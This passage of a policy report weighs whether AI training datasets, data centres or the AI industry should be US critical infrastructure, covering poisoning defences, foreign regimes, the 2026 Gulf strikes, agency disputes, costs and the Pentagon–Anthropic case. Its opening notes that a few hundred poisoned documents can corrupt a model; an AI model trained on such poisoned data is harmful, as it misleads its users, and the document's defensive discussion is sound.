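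The agencies recommend keeping a signed record of where data came from and how it changed, encrypting the data, and limiting who can access it. For datasets that are lists of web addresses, they want maintainers to publish hashes and users to discard any content that doesn't match. For sources like Wikipedia, they suggest randomising the order in which pages are copied or holding back edits for review. Raw web crawls are the hardest to check because there is no trusted original to compare them with. The agencies suggest trusting a claim in a crawl only if many separate sites carry it, and advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it yet.

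The agencies proposed adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples, provided there were few of them, but five months later Souly and colleagues showed that a few hundred poisoned documents could work however much clean text surrounded them. The agencies were more cautious about filtering, which they called a "best-effort endeavor" because nobody could yet prescribe a precise method.

### The bulk data rule

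A Justice Department rule on bulk sensitive data is binding, but it is meant to stop China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from acquiring large collections of Americans' personal data, which is a different danger. President Biden ordered the rule in 2024, and most of it took effect in April 2025. It covers six types of data and sets lower thresholds for more sensitive types. The threshold is more than 100 people for genetic data, more than 10,000 for health or financial records, and more than 100,000 for ordinary identifiers such as names linked to account numbers. The rule still applies if names are removed.

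The rule forbids selling such data to buyers connected with those countries. Some other deals, such as hiring a supplier there to handle the data, are legal if the American company meets CISA's security requirements. Some datasets are therefore already subject to binding CISA requirements, though nobody has designated them as critical infrastructure.

One of the examples in the Justice Department's rule covers AI directly. A company sells access to a chatbot knowing that it can reproduce the sensitive records it was trained on, and the department treats this as a sale of the records. But the rule excludes data that is already lawfully public through government records or widely distributed media, which exempts much of an ordinary web crawl, and it does not address data poisoning.

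### National data programmes

Governments are also building training datasets. Trump's November 2025 order on the Genesis Mission told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers with federal scientific data on one platform for training AI models, and to follow federal rules on cybersecurity and classified information. Because the government runs that platform, its datasets are protected without being designated critical infrastructure.

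The EU's regulation on health data, in force since March 2025, will let researchers and companies apply to use medical records for purposes that include training AI. Most of these provisions are due to apply from 2029. Users will work inside secure computing environments and take away only results that do not identify anyone.

China set up a National Data Administration in 2023, which has promoted high-quality datasets for AI and regional centres where workers label data. China comes closest to designating data itself. Its 2021 Data Security Law grades data by its importance and by the harm that would result from tampering, destruction, leaks or misuse. The strictest grade, "core data", covers matters such as national security and the lifelines of the economy. The law's wording covers both theft and poisoning, which the American definition handles awkwardly, though it does not single out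 training corpora.

### Privacy, copyright and open access

Web crawls contain personal details that people never meant to give an AI company, and European law lets people ask for their data to be deleted in many circumstances. Keeping a protected master copy for decades would make those requests harder to honor. However, maintainers could protect a corpus and still delete from it, as long as they recorded each deletion. Sometimes they have to delete material, as when Stanford researchers found links to child abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset of web images, in 2023. Its makers withdrew it and later released a cleaned version.

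Copyright raises a similar conflict. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, The Atlantic found millions of news articles in Common Crawl's archive, many of them normally behind a paywall. The New York Times asked in July 2023 for its articles to be removed, but many were still there in 2025. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that Common Crawl replied that it had made the requested changes "to the extent technically possible". Its files are hard to alter once published, which helps prevent tampering but hinders publishers who want their work removed.

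Publishers could reasonably fear that an official label would help developers argue that copying their work serves a national need. In the United States, designation does not change copyright law or make an unlawful collection lawful. When Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, it also agreed to destroy those files. If the government had designated that corpus as critical infrastructure, the settlement would have required Anthropic to destroy files officially considered vital to the nation.

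Wikipedia and the public scientific archives are valuable because anyone can use them, and Wikipedia is also valuable because anyone can edit it. Heavy security could ruin that openness. Hashes and delayed snapshots avoid this problem because they protect only the copies that developers download and leave the live sites open.

Keeping the government out of disputes over content would be harder. An agency responsible for the integrity of Wikipedia would eventually have to decide whether a disputed edit was an attack or an opinion. The NSA and its partners already advise developers to remove "inaccurate or misleading information" from training data, and cite an order by Trump requiring AI without "ideological bias". Developers can choose whether to follow that advice, but officials who applied the same test to a public encyclopaedia would come close to censorship. A government could avoid much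 of this by paying for hashes, backups and security staff while leaving all content decisions to the editors.

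## Does AI, with its data centres, need a sector of its own?

Data centres are the part of AI that most resembles ordinary infrastructure. They stand at fixed addresses, use as much power as a town, and cannot be restored from a copy if they burn down. Britain and Australia have already brought them into their critical infrastructure regimes. In 2026 one American group asked the US government to create a sector for AI data centres, and another asked for one covering the whole AI industry. There is good evidence that the United States depends on data centres, but the case for a separate AI sector is weaker, mainly because existing sectors already cover most of what it would include.

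### What Britain and Australia did

In September 2024, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, designated data centres critical national infrastructure, the first addition to the British list in almost a decade. The government set up a team of officials to watch for threats to data centres, gave operators priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre, and promised to coordinate the emergency services after an incident.

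Kyle's decision imposed no security duties, so it had much the same effect as American sector status. The government proposed legal duties separately, in a November 2025 bill. As introduced, the bill covered data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or at least 10 megawatts if the owner used the site only for its own work.

Australia went further in 2021, when it amended its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act. The act had covered four sectors, and the amendments raised the number to eleven, including data storage and processing. A provider's site counts if its main use is to hold or process important data for a government or for other critical infrastructure. Important data includes personal information about at least 20,000 people and anything needed to run a power station or a port. Operators of these sites have to:

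- enter them in a confidential government register;
- report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours and lesser ones within 72;
- keep a written programme for managing risks from hackers, staff, suppliers and physical hazards.

As a last resort, the home affairs minister can send in the country's signals intelligence agency to deal with an attack, if the prime minister and the defence minister agree.

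The Australian test depends on who the customers are. A huge data centre that only trains its owner's models would probably fall outside it, while a small one that holds hospital records could qualify. This fits the idea of critical infrastructure better than a size test does, because it is based on what other people would lose. But it is harder to apply, because operators have to know what their customers store.

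### How the United States covers data centres today

American data centres fall partly under the information technology sector and partly under communications, as Montgomery (2026) told a House subcommittee on April 29. A bank's own data centre is treated as part of the bank, whose lead agency is the Treasury. Companies that sell cloud services to federal agencies must meet FedRAMP standards, but those standards don't protect private customers' systems. The American Security Project says no general federal rule requires background checks for people who work in AI data centres.

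Representative Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, complained that the present framework "does not clearly answer which federal agency is responsible" for data centres, according to ClearanceJobs' *Congress questions whether AI data centers should be declared critical infrastructure* (2026). For commercial data centres the answer is fairly clear, because CISA leads both the information technology and the communications sectors. But CISA has done little in that role. Its last public plan for communications dates from 2015, and the two sectors' joint task force on supply chains expired in January 2026. In 2021 GAO asked CISA to assess whether its help to the communications sector was effective, and Montgomery said the request was still open.

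Companies founded the information technology sector's information sharing centre in 2000, and it takes no government money. Scott Algeier, who runs it, testified alongside Visner (2026), who chairs the board of the equivalent centre for space. Algeier said the IT centre's members already included data centres, cloud providers, chip makers and AI companies.

The Environmental Protection Agency leads on water, the Department of Energy on power and CISA on data centres, but nobody has clear responsibility for the places where the three systems meet. The largest data centres can use 5 million gallons of water a day, often from small utilities with hardly any technical staff. The American Security Project warns that an attacker who controlled a data centre's workload could make its demand for power jump or drop by more than 100 megawatts. Data centres have already disconnected unexpectedly from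 the eastern and Texas grids. Creating a data centre sector would not by itself settle who is responsible, and the American Security Project separately recommends a permanent body in which the three agencies would map the dependencies between these systems and run joint exercises.

### The strikes in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards attacked Amazon data centres in the Gulf with drones. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. It counts three damaged sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, while Montgomery counts two. Amazon reported two direct hits in the Emirates and damage in Bahrain from a drone that struck nearby, which would explain the difference.

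According to Montgomery, the loss of one centre did not disrupt services much. The second strike left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi unable to use transport, food delivery and financial services. Cloud companies divide each region into zones, groups of buildings with separate power, so that customers can keep copies of their systems in more than one. Amazon's Emirates region has three zones, and the drones hit two, so spare capacity designed for the loss of one was no longer enough.

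Iranian state media said the purpose of the strikes was to find out whether the data centres supported American military and intelligence work. Montgomery judged that the strikes had failed to weaken the American military.

A more ordinary failure did wider damage in October 2025, when a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses disabled one of Amazon's American cloud regions for less than a day. The outage disrupted payment apps, airlines, telephone companies and some global banks, and Montgomery cites an estimate that it may have cost the world economy billions of dollars. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 63% of the cloud market, so a serious fault at any of them will affect many industries.

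These are good reasons to treat data centres as critical infrastructure, but poor evidence about AI. People in Dubai lost the ability to pay for things and get around, and those services would have run in the cloud even if nobody had invented chatbots. Neither Montgomery nor the American Security Project reports any harm from the loss of an AI model. American designation would also do little for sites abroad, because no legal framework defines the government's obligations to privately owned data centres in other countries.

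Physical loss is harder to recover from than a software fault, and spare capacity is scarce. The American Security Project estimates that about 1% of data centre capacity is available to new customers and expects it to stay that way for years. Suppose a region has 4,000 megawatts of capacity, of which 1%, or 40 megawatts, is unused. If a fire destroys a 200-megawatt site, the other sites can immediately take over only a fifth of its work.

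Operators could free up computing capacity by pausing the training of new models, which can usually wait a few weeks. But somebody would have to decide whose training stops and whose work takes its place, and competing companies would find that hard to settle during an emergency. Agreeing on an order of priority beforehand is one of the more useful things a council of operators and officials could do.

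### Two proposals for a seventeenth sector

The American Security Project wants President Trump to amend or replace NSM-22 and make AI data centres the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as lead agency. The sector would include only sites with more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI work, a threshold taken from Trump's July 2025 order on data centre permits. CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write minimum security standards based on the sensitivity of a site's work, its size and how heavily it relied on shared power and water.

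The group also says that by 2030 the country needs at least $500 billion more for AI computing than current projections and $2 billion more for physical and cyber defences. The extra spending on defences would be 0.4% of the extra spending on computing.

This threshold fits the Gulf evidence badly. A cloud site that hosts banks, airlines and hospitals could fall below the threshold, or be excluded because most of its work has nothing to do with AI. A vast site used only for training would qualify, although no outside customer would notice if it closed for a week. The plan would protect model weights only as part of a site's contents.

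Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes something much broader. Its AI sector has four parts, which it nicknames brains, brawn, building blocks and benefit delivery:

- the models and the software around them, including model weights;
- the data centres and other computing equipment;
- the design and manufacture of AI chips;
- the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would sort AI systems by how advanced they are, what people use them for and how much harm they could do, to decide which organisations belonged in the sector. The lead agency would work with other agencies and companies on standards for the entire chain. It would also coordinate the use of powers such as those in the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Intelligence agencies would assess threats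 to the sector and share what they could. CyberScoop reported that the group wanted CISA in charge.

Both groups count on designation to bring the new sector under CIRCIA's reporting rules. Designation might instead place it outside them, because the act's wording may not cover a seventeenth sector.

### CISA's four criteria

In 2021, CISA proposed four criteria for judging whether an industry should become a sector:

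1. Its assets, systems or networks provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
2. Disruption of the sector would have a debilitating impact on national security, the economy, or public health or safety.
3. Existing rules, policies and institutions do not adequately manage the risks across the sector.
4. The sector would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that designation brings.

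Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI meets all four.

Organisations that exist mainly for AI share a common function, but it is hard to decide which ones belong in the sector. Amazon and Microsoft do not exist mainly for AI. The group applies its test to facilities as well as companies, so one Microsoft data centre could belong to the AI sector while another stayed in information technology. Power plants built on site for data centres would also count as AI infrastructure, although the energy sector already covers power generation. Data centres alone more clearly share a function, since they all store and process data for somebody.

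CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has doubts about AI as a category of critical infrastructure. In GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he describes AI as a capability that comes out of critical infrastructure, and calls only its inputs, such as communications networks and data centres, "probably critical". That distinction does not by itself rule out an AI sector, since electricity also comes out of infrastructure and the United States has an energy sector. But the energy sector mostly protects plants, pipelines and wires, so the comparison supports the case for data centres more than the case for models.

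**Debilitating impact.** Americans for Responsible Innovation has collected much evidence that important institutions use AI. In 2026 the Pentagon made Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI system for military command, a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade. In one survey, the share of chief operating officers whose companies used AI to manage cybersecurity rose from 17% in May 2023 to 55% in August 2024. The American Security Project counts more than 440 "high-impact" government uses of AI, in which the system's output is the main basis for a decision with serious effects on people or national security.

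Some of this evidence concerns small, specialised models, such as most banks' fraud detectors, which would keep working if every frontier developer closed. The 440 government uses are more worrying, but a count does not show what an agency would do if its system failed. Staff might go back to making the decisions, more slowly, or the agency might already have dismissed them. The sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026 caused no evident national disruption, though customers had barely begun to use them.

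The group's best argument is that if a flaw spread through a model that many sectors shared, no single sector's lead agency would see the whole pattern. This danger from concentration is real, but officials cannot yet say how large it is because nobody has mapped which services rely on which models. Such a map would be worth making whether or not AI became a sector. The October 2025 outage and the Gulf strikes already provide the evidence for data centres that is missing for models.

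AI faces dangers that the older sectors don't, including data poisoning, the theft of weights, and distillation. Americans for Responsible Innovation is right that no federal agency has clear authority to make developers guard against them. Sector status would not give any agency that authority. The group evidently recognises this, since it also asks Congress to authorise security baselines.

Some companies want less regulation, or at least better-coordinated regulation. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a trade association for broadband companies, testified at the April hearing that several agencies already claim authority over technology supply chains, each with its own rules. He asked Congress to align those powers before adding more. USTelecom's members would have to pay to comply with any new rules, but the overlaps he described do exist, and a new sector made from parts of two others would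 probably create a few more.

Developers, cloud companies and utilities clearly have useful information to share, but it is harder to show that they need a new sector to share it. Without designating anything as critical infrastructure, the White House announced a group in July 2026 in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software flaws found by AI and coordinate their responses (*US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, Insurance Journal, 2026).

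A new sector would also need staff. Montgomery told the subcommittee, citing press reports, that CISA's division for working with outside partners lost as much as 95% of its staff in 2025. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that the president's latest budget would remove up to 766 more jobs from CISA, although the agency was also planning to hire. CISA now prefers to recruit generalists, as Geller reported, but a new AI sector would need some officials who worked almost entirely on AI.

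Some people at security companies that might gain business from a data centre sector share this doubt. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that Washington has a habit of "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it". Doc McConnell of Finite State thought that data centre owners would benefit from responding to incidents together, but that the designation alone might not solve the problem.

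AI clearly meets one of the four criteria, that existing arrangements leave a gap, but designation would only partly close it. Data centres clearly meet the first two, but their case on the other two is weaker because they already have a lead agency and an information sharing centre.

### Why officials turned down space and the bioeconomy

In 2024 the Biden administration declined to create new critical infrastructure sectors for space and the bioeconomy. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not make sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy "were not unique enough to merit a new sector".

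The group thinks neither objection applies to AI. The Pentagon and the Federal Communications Commission already oversee much of the space industry, whereas AI has no comparable regulator. AI's risks, unlike those of the bioeconomy, also have no close parallel elsewhere.

The answer about the bioeconomy is convincing, since no other industry has to worry about losing its main product in a two-terabyte file. The answer about space is weaker. Officials said they refused space its own sector because it was mixed into everything else, and did not cite its regulators. The same group's case for AI relies on how deeply AI is interwoven with other industries, so the better it makes that case, the more the officials' reason for refusing space applies to AI.

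Montgomery argues that this kind of entanglement makes a separate sector necessary, because otherwise each agency sees only its own piece. Montgomery wants Congress to make space the seventeenth sector, with NASA as lead agency and no new regulatory powers. If Congress agreed, AI would be a candidate for the eighteenth.

The space industry hasn't waited to be designated a critical infrastructure sector. Its information sharing centre has more than 120 members and opened a watch centre in Colorado in 2023. Visner said it also had agreements with several federal agencies and with cybersecurity authorities in Europe, Asia and elsewhere. AI developers could do all of this without being designated either.

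### Who would lead it?

Every sector needs a lead agency, and a dispute over which agency that should be could prevent the creation of an AI sector. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that the effort to designate space had been "as complicated as trying to find an owner", because everyone in government has to agree on who is in charge. He predicted a turf war over AI too.

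By the spring of 2026, the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials friendly to the industry were already in a struggle over AI, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Trump dropped a planned executive order on AI at the last minute, and announcements about model testing disappeared from a Commerce Department agency's website.

An order in June gave parts of the work on AI and cybersecurity to CISA, the Treasury and the National Security Agency, but it did not settle the matter. The law and policy institute the Brennan Center read the order as turning to the Treasury to fill a gap in leadership. It objected that the Treasury understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to run the government's whole response to AI. The Commerce Department also claimed wide authority over access to models, although the order gave it only a consulting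 role in designing the tests.

There are respectable arguments for several agencies.

- CISA already leads eight sectors alone, including the two that contain most data centres, and its job is to coordinate the rest. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the Americans for Responsible Innovation report, told CyberScoop that this was why it made the most sense. Its weakness is its lack of staff.
- The Treasury has the trust of companies. One source told Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) that infrastructure operators saw its secretary, Scott Bessent, as "a sober actor". Amazon went to Bessent in June with its safety concerns about Anthropic.
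- The Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, so it probably knows the technology best. But it also promotes American industry abroad and controls exports, and a developer might hesitate to describe its weaknesses to an agency that could cut off its foreign customers.
- The National Security Agency knows the most about foreign spies, but it is a secretive military organisation and would be an awkward host for open meetings with hospitals and utilities.

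CISA has the strongest formal claim to lead an AI sector, but its standing within the administration is poor. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported on November 2 that CISA had been absent from public discussion of the new task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. A president who does not give CISA a visible part in the task force seems unlikely to put it in charge of an AI sector.

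If an agency other than CISA led an AI sector, companies could have to deal with more agencies than they do now. Suppose a fire at a Virginia data centre cuts off a model that a bank uses to answer its customers. Today the bank would deal with the Treasury, and the data centre's owner and the model's developer would both deal with CISA. If Commerce led the AI sector, the owner might have to call Commerce about its AI servers and CISA about its other servers.

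Bob Kolasky, the former CISA official, told CyberScoop that directing a new sector to function like the other sixteen would not mean much, because those sixteen "are all over the place in terms of how they're functioning". Kolasky still thinks CISA is well placed to lead. But every sector will rely on AI and will have to understand its own dependence on it. The lead agency for hospitals is better placed than an AI agency to know what happens on a ward when a model goes down.

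### Ways in without a new sector

Washington could bring AI companies into the system in at least three other ways. The table compares them with a new sector.

| Route | Who decides | What it would cover | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sector | The president, on the homeland security secretary's recommendation, or Congress | All AI data centres, or the whole AI industry | Visible, with its own plan and council | Needs a new choice of lead agency and may fall outside CIRCIA |
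| Subsector of information technology | The president, on the secretary's recommendation, or Congress | Data centres, AI developers or both | CISA stays in charge and CIRCIA is more likely to apply | Spans two sectors, since data centres also belong to communications |
| ANCHOR-CI | CISA's director | Particular companies, or an industry council | Quick, and can include developers, cloud companies and utilities | Lasts two years at a time and depends on CISA's director |
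| Systemically Important Entities | CISA's director, under NSM-22 | A few companies that the country could not easily do without | Puts limited help where a failure would do most damage | The list is secret and could disappear with NSM-22 |

A subsector suits data centres best. Jeh Johnson created one for election offices in a single announcement, though by law the president now makes that decision. Any dispute over jurisdiction would be smaller, because CISA already leads both of the sectors involved. Officials could adopt Australia's test and include data centres based on the customers they serve, which would cover the sites that run payments and hospital records and exclude most of those used only for training. A subsector would not guarantee funding, since election offices lost much of theirs in 2025 even though their subsector survived.

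For developers, ANCHOR-CI is more practical. Hayden pointed out that it lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. A developer can already call itself part of the information technology sector, so the actual gain would be a seat on the council where companies and officials talk. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Andersen has said the new framework will let CISA set up groups on particular topics. A group on the security of model weights could include five or six developers, the cloud companies that host them, and intelligence officers with relevant information. It would not need to decide whether the weights met the 2001 definition.

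The list of Systemically Important Entities is closest to the way CISA now wants to work. Andersen told GovCIO Media that the agency was moving away from broad sectors and towards the "crown jewels" whose loss would hurt the country most. In September, Andersen said that CISA must concentrate its limited resources on the gravest risks, MeriTalk reported. Under that approach, a cloud company that hosts thousands of essential services would rank near the top of the list, whether or not it had its own sector. A frontier AI developer might join the list later, once officials could name the services that would fail without its models.

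## What could designation cost?

Sector status places few duties on a company, so most of the harm from designation would come later, from the laws, official demands and investor expectations attached to it. The United States has already had disputes over several of these problems, mostly under other laws.

### Rules that spread across the economy

*Critical Risks*, an early 2024 essay from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, warns that Congress could end up regulating most of the economy if it tied AI rules to the current definition of critical infrastructure. The essay is about laws on the AI that infrastructure companies use, but its reasoning also applies to a critical infrastructure sector for AI.

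The essay shows how broad the sixteen critical infrastructure sectors have become. CISA's profile of the chemicals sector includes perfume, bookbinding and vehicle paint, while commercial facilities include hotels, casinos and 2.1 million office buildings and shopping centres. Using CISA's documents, the essay puts chemicals at 25% of the American economy, commercial facilities at 20% and health care at 17.4%, a total of 62.4%. That total is probably too high, since the chemicals figure seems to count industries that merely use chemicals, but few large companies fall outside all sixteen sectors.

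This breadth did little harm while the sectors existed mainly to share warnings, because officials looking for threats want to hear from as many industries as possible. It becomes a problem when Congress attaches duties to membership in a sector, as it did with incident reporting in CIRCIA. Companies then can't tell whether a rule will cover them, and an agency with too few inspectors has to choose its own priorities.

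The essay's main example is a 2023 bill by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, which expired at the end of that Congress. Its sponsors wanted light rules for AI that had a significant effect on the "direct management and operation" of critical infrastructure. The Mercatus Center pointed out that ride-sharing belongs to the transportation sector, so the bill would probably have covered a driverless taxi.

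If AI were designated a critical infrastructure sector, limiting a law to AI systems that operate critical infrastructure would barely narrow it, because a model answering a customer's question would qualify. A law that Congress meant for power stations could then apply to every chatbot from a company in the sector.

The best way to limit these costs is to keep the sectors broad but attach duties only to a short list. CISA's focus on "crown jewels", reported by GovCIO Media, is already a move in that direction. The Mercatus Center wants Congress to write the criteria into law, because an agency that draws up its own list can keep adding to it. For AI, the list could name developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) favours regulating a frontier developer's activities as a whole, which would also cover its secret training methods and the risk of sabotage by its staff.

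### Costs that favour the largest developers

Many security costs are about the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose a rule requires audits, vetted staff and round-the-clock monitoring that together cost $20 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, and a start-up with $40 million would spend half.

There is some evidence of this effect from privacy law. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the supplier market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained market share. Most of these changes had faded by the end of the year,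 though they lasted in advertising.

The American Security Project, which supports designation, also blames overlapping regulations for market concentration that creates "single points of failure at the national scale" in *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). The group expects that making data centres a critical infrastructure sector with common standards would reduce the overlap. That could happen if the new standards replaced old ones, but sector status doesn't give anyone the power to repeal another agency's rules.

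Official recognition can also help large companies directly. RUSI suggests that giving the government early access could help a developer win contracts, and that being a "trusted partner" may be commercially valuable. Hospitals and banks might reasonably prefer a supplier with a seat on a government council.

Congress could limit these effects by applying duties only to the most capable models, which few small companies train. A small laboratory might still build such a model cheaply. Its weights would be as dangerous if stolen as a large company's, so an exemption based on size would leave a security gap. A grant or access to a shared secure computing site would suit the laboratory better than an exemption.

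### What would a secrecy duty mean for open models?

A developer that publishes its weights cannot also keep them secret. If Congress required companies to protect the confidentiality of designated weights, it would have to decide what to do about open-weight models, and each obvious answer has a serious drawback:

- A duty on every frontier developer would make it illegal to publish a frontier model.
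- A duty covering only weights that a company had chosen to keep private would let the company escape the cost by publishing them, which would give every thief a copy.
- A ban on publishing models above a certain level of ability would need tests and regular revision, and developers might not know whether they could publish a model until they had paid to train it.

A ban would also make the country less resilient. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep working if a commercial service fails or a supplier closes. American rules would not remove foreign models from the internet. RUSI notes that the Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most downloaded on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. If American companies stopped publishing, users who needed open weights would have more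 reason to choose Chinese ones.

These costs would come from a confidentiality duty, which Congress would have to enact separately. Designation alone would not make it illegal to publish weights. An open-weight publisher could easily meet other security duties. It could guard a model until release day, test it for dangerous abilities first, and sign the published file so that users could detect tampering.

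### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon used a security label to pressure Anthropic, an American AI company. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

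Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's executives on February 24 and gave them three days to yield. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records his two threats. One was to designate the company a supply chain risk. The other was to invoke the Defense Production Act, designate the company as essential to national security, and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

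Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the same day that no military contractor could do business with the company, and he signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" on contract language.

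Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, defines the risk similarly but refers to "any person" rather than an "adversary". According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the second law could keep a company out of all federal contracts.

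On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic under the first law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law did not let Hegseth ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and it did not dispute that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

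On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the second law. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account from a technology trade association, explains that the majority did not require a bad motive, and that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon considers unreasonably restrictive.

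On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). There is no sign that the court had decided by early December, so the designation under the second law still stands.

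The government also has a serious argument, which Thayer (2026) makes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer argues that a military cannot plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason for Hegseth's original ban. Government lawyers later narrowed the ban, telling the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

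### Could a critical infrastructure label work the same way?

The two designations have nearly opposite purposes in law, and Hegseth's other threat, the Defense Production Act, is different again.

| | Critical infrastructure | Supply chain risk | Defense Production Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To protect the country from losing a service | To protect government systems from a supplier | To get the government what it needs for national defence |
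| Test | Loss would have a debilitating effect | Somebody could sabotage or manipulate a system | The president considers an order necessary for national defence |
| Effect on the company | Offers of help and few duties | Exclusion from government contracts | A duty to put the government's orders first |

A critical infrastructure designation might have strengthened Hegseth's threat of compulsion, though it could not have banned Claude from federal offices. When he made the threat, the Defense Production Act's definition of national defence already included protecting critical infrastructure, so an official finding that AI models were critical would have helped the government argue that the act applied. Courts do not seem to have settled whether the act lets a president force a company to remove limits from its product.

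Officials would also have less visible ways to put pressure on companies. CISA's director can drop a company from the ANCHOR-CI councils, and a company that relied on classified warnings might hesitate to criticise the agency that supplied them. RUSI argues that developers negotiate with Washington one at a time because they have no shared standard for government access, and that a company Washington has just labelled a risk can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request. A June 2026 executive order asks for early access to models above a certain threshold, but the threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it evenly. The Senate bill that King & Spalding describes would require developers to give the National Security Agency access.

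Declining to designate AI would not take away any of the powers that the government used against Anthropic. Designation might have helped the company in court. Lin treated the proposal to call Anthropic essential as evidence that officials did not really fear it, and a formal finding that the country depended on its models could have been similar evidence. But designation might have hurt the company under the appeals court's reasoning, because the more the military depends on a model, the more damage its maker can do by refusing a request.

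A law could reduce the danger by publishing the criteria for designation, giving companies notice and a right to reply, and barring officials from using designation to extract contract terms. RUSI contrasts the secret American threshold with the EU's AI Act, which publicly sets out when regulators may examine a model.

### Would Washington rescue a vital company?

Investors lend to a company at lower interest rates if they expect the government to save it. The government did not legally guarantee the debts of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that Congress created, but investors believed it would cover them. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2001 that this belief let the two companies borrow at rates roughly 0.4 percentage points lower than similar companies paid. On $100 billion of debt, that would save $400 million a year. In 2008 the government took over both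 companies, and taxpayers put in more than $180 billion.

The question of federal support for AI companies came up in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop", or guarantee, could help finance the company's chips. She withdrew the remark within hours. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major frontier developers and others would replace any that failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, and had discussed them only for chip factories. He put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, some 70 times its annual revenue of about $20 billion.

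Nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI (2025) wrote to the White House science office, welcoming the administration's recognition of how critical AI is to national interests. It asked for wider tax credits and for loans or loan guarantees to help manufacturers expand. OpenAI didn't ask for a rescue, but its letter shows how easily a claim to national importance leads to a request for public money.

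Sacks's promise to let a developer fail is believable only if rivals can replace that developer. If CISA announced that losing one developer would be debilitating, it would imply that rivals could not replace it, and lenders would have reason to doubt the promise.

But belonging to a critical infrastructure sector has not guaranteed a government rescue. Lehman Brothers was part of the financial services sector when the government let it collapse in 2008. The California utility PG&E went bankrupt in 2019 and kept supplying power while its creditors and shareholders argued over the losses. A bankrupt AI developer could also keep operating, or sell its weights to a company able to run them. Governments also support companies without designating them, as the Trump administration did in 2025 when it took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel.

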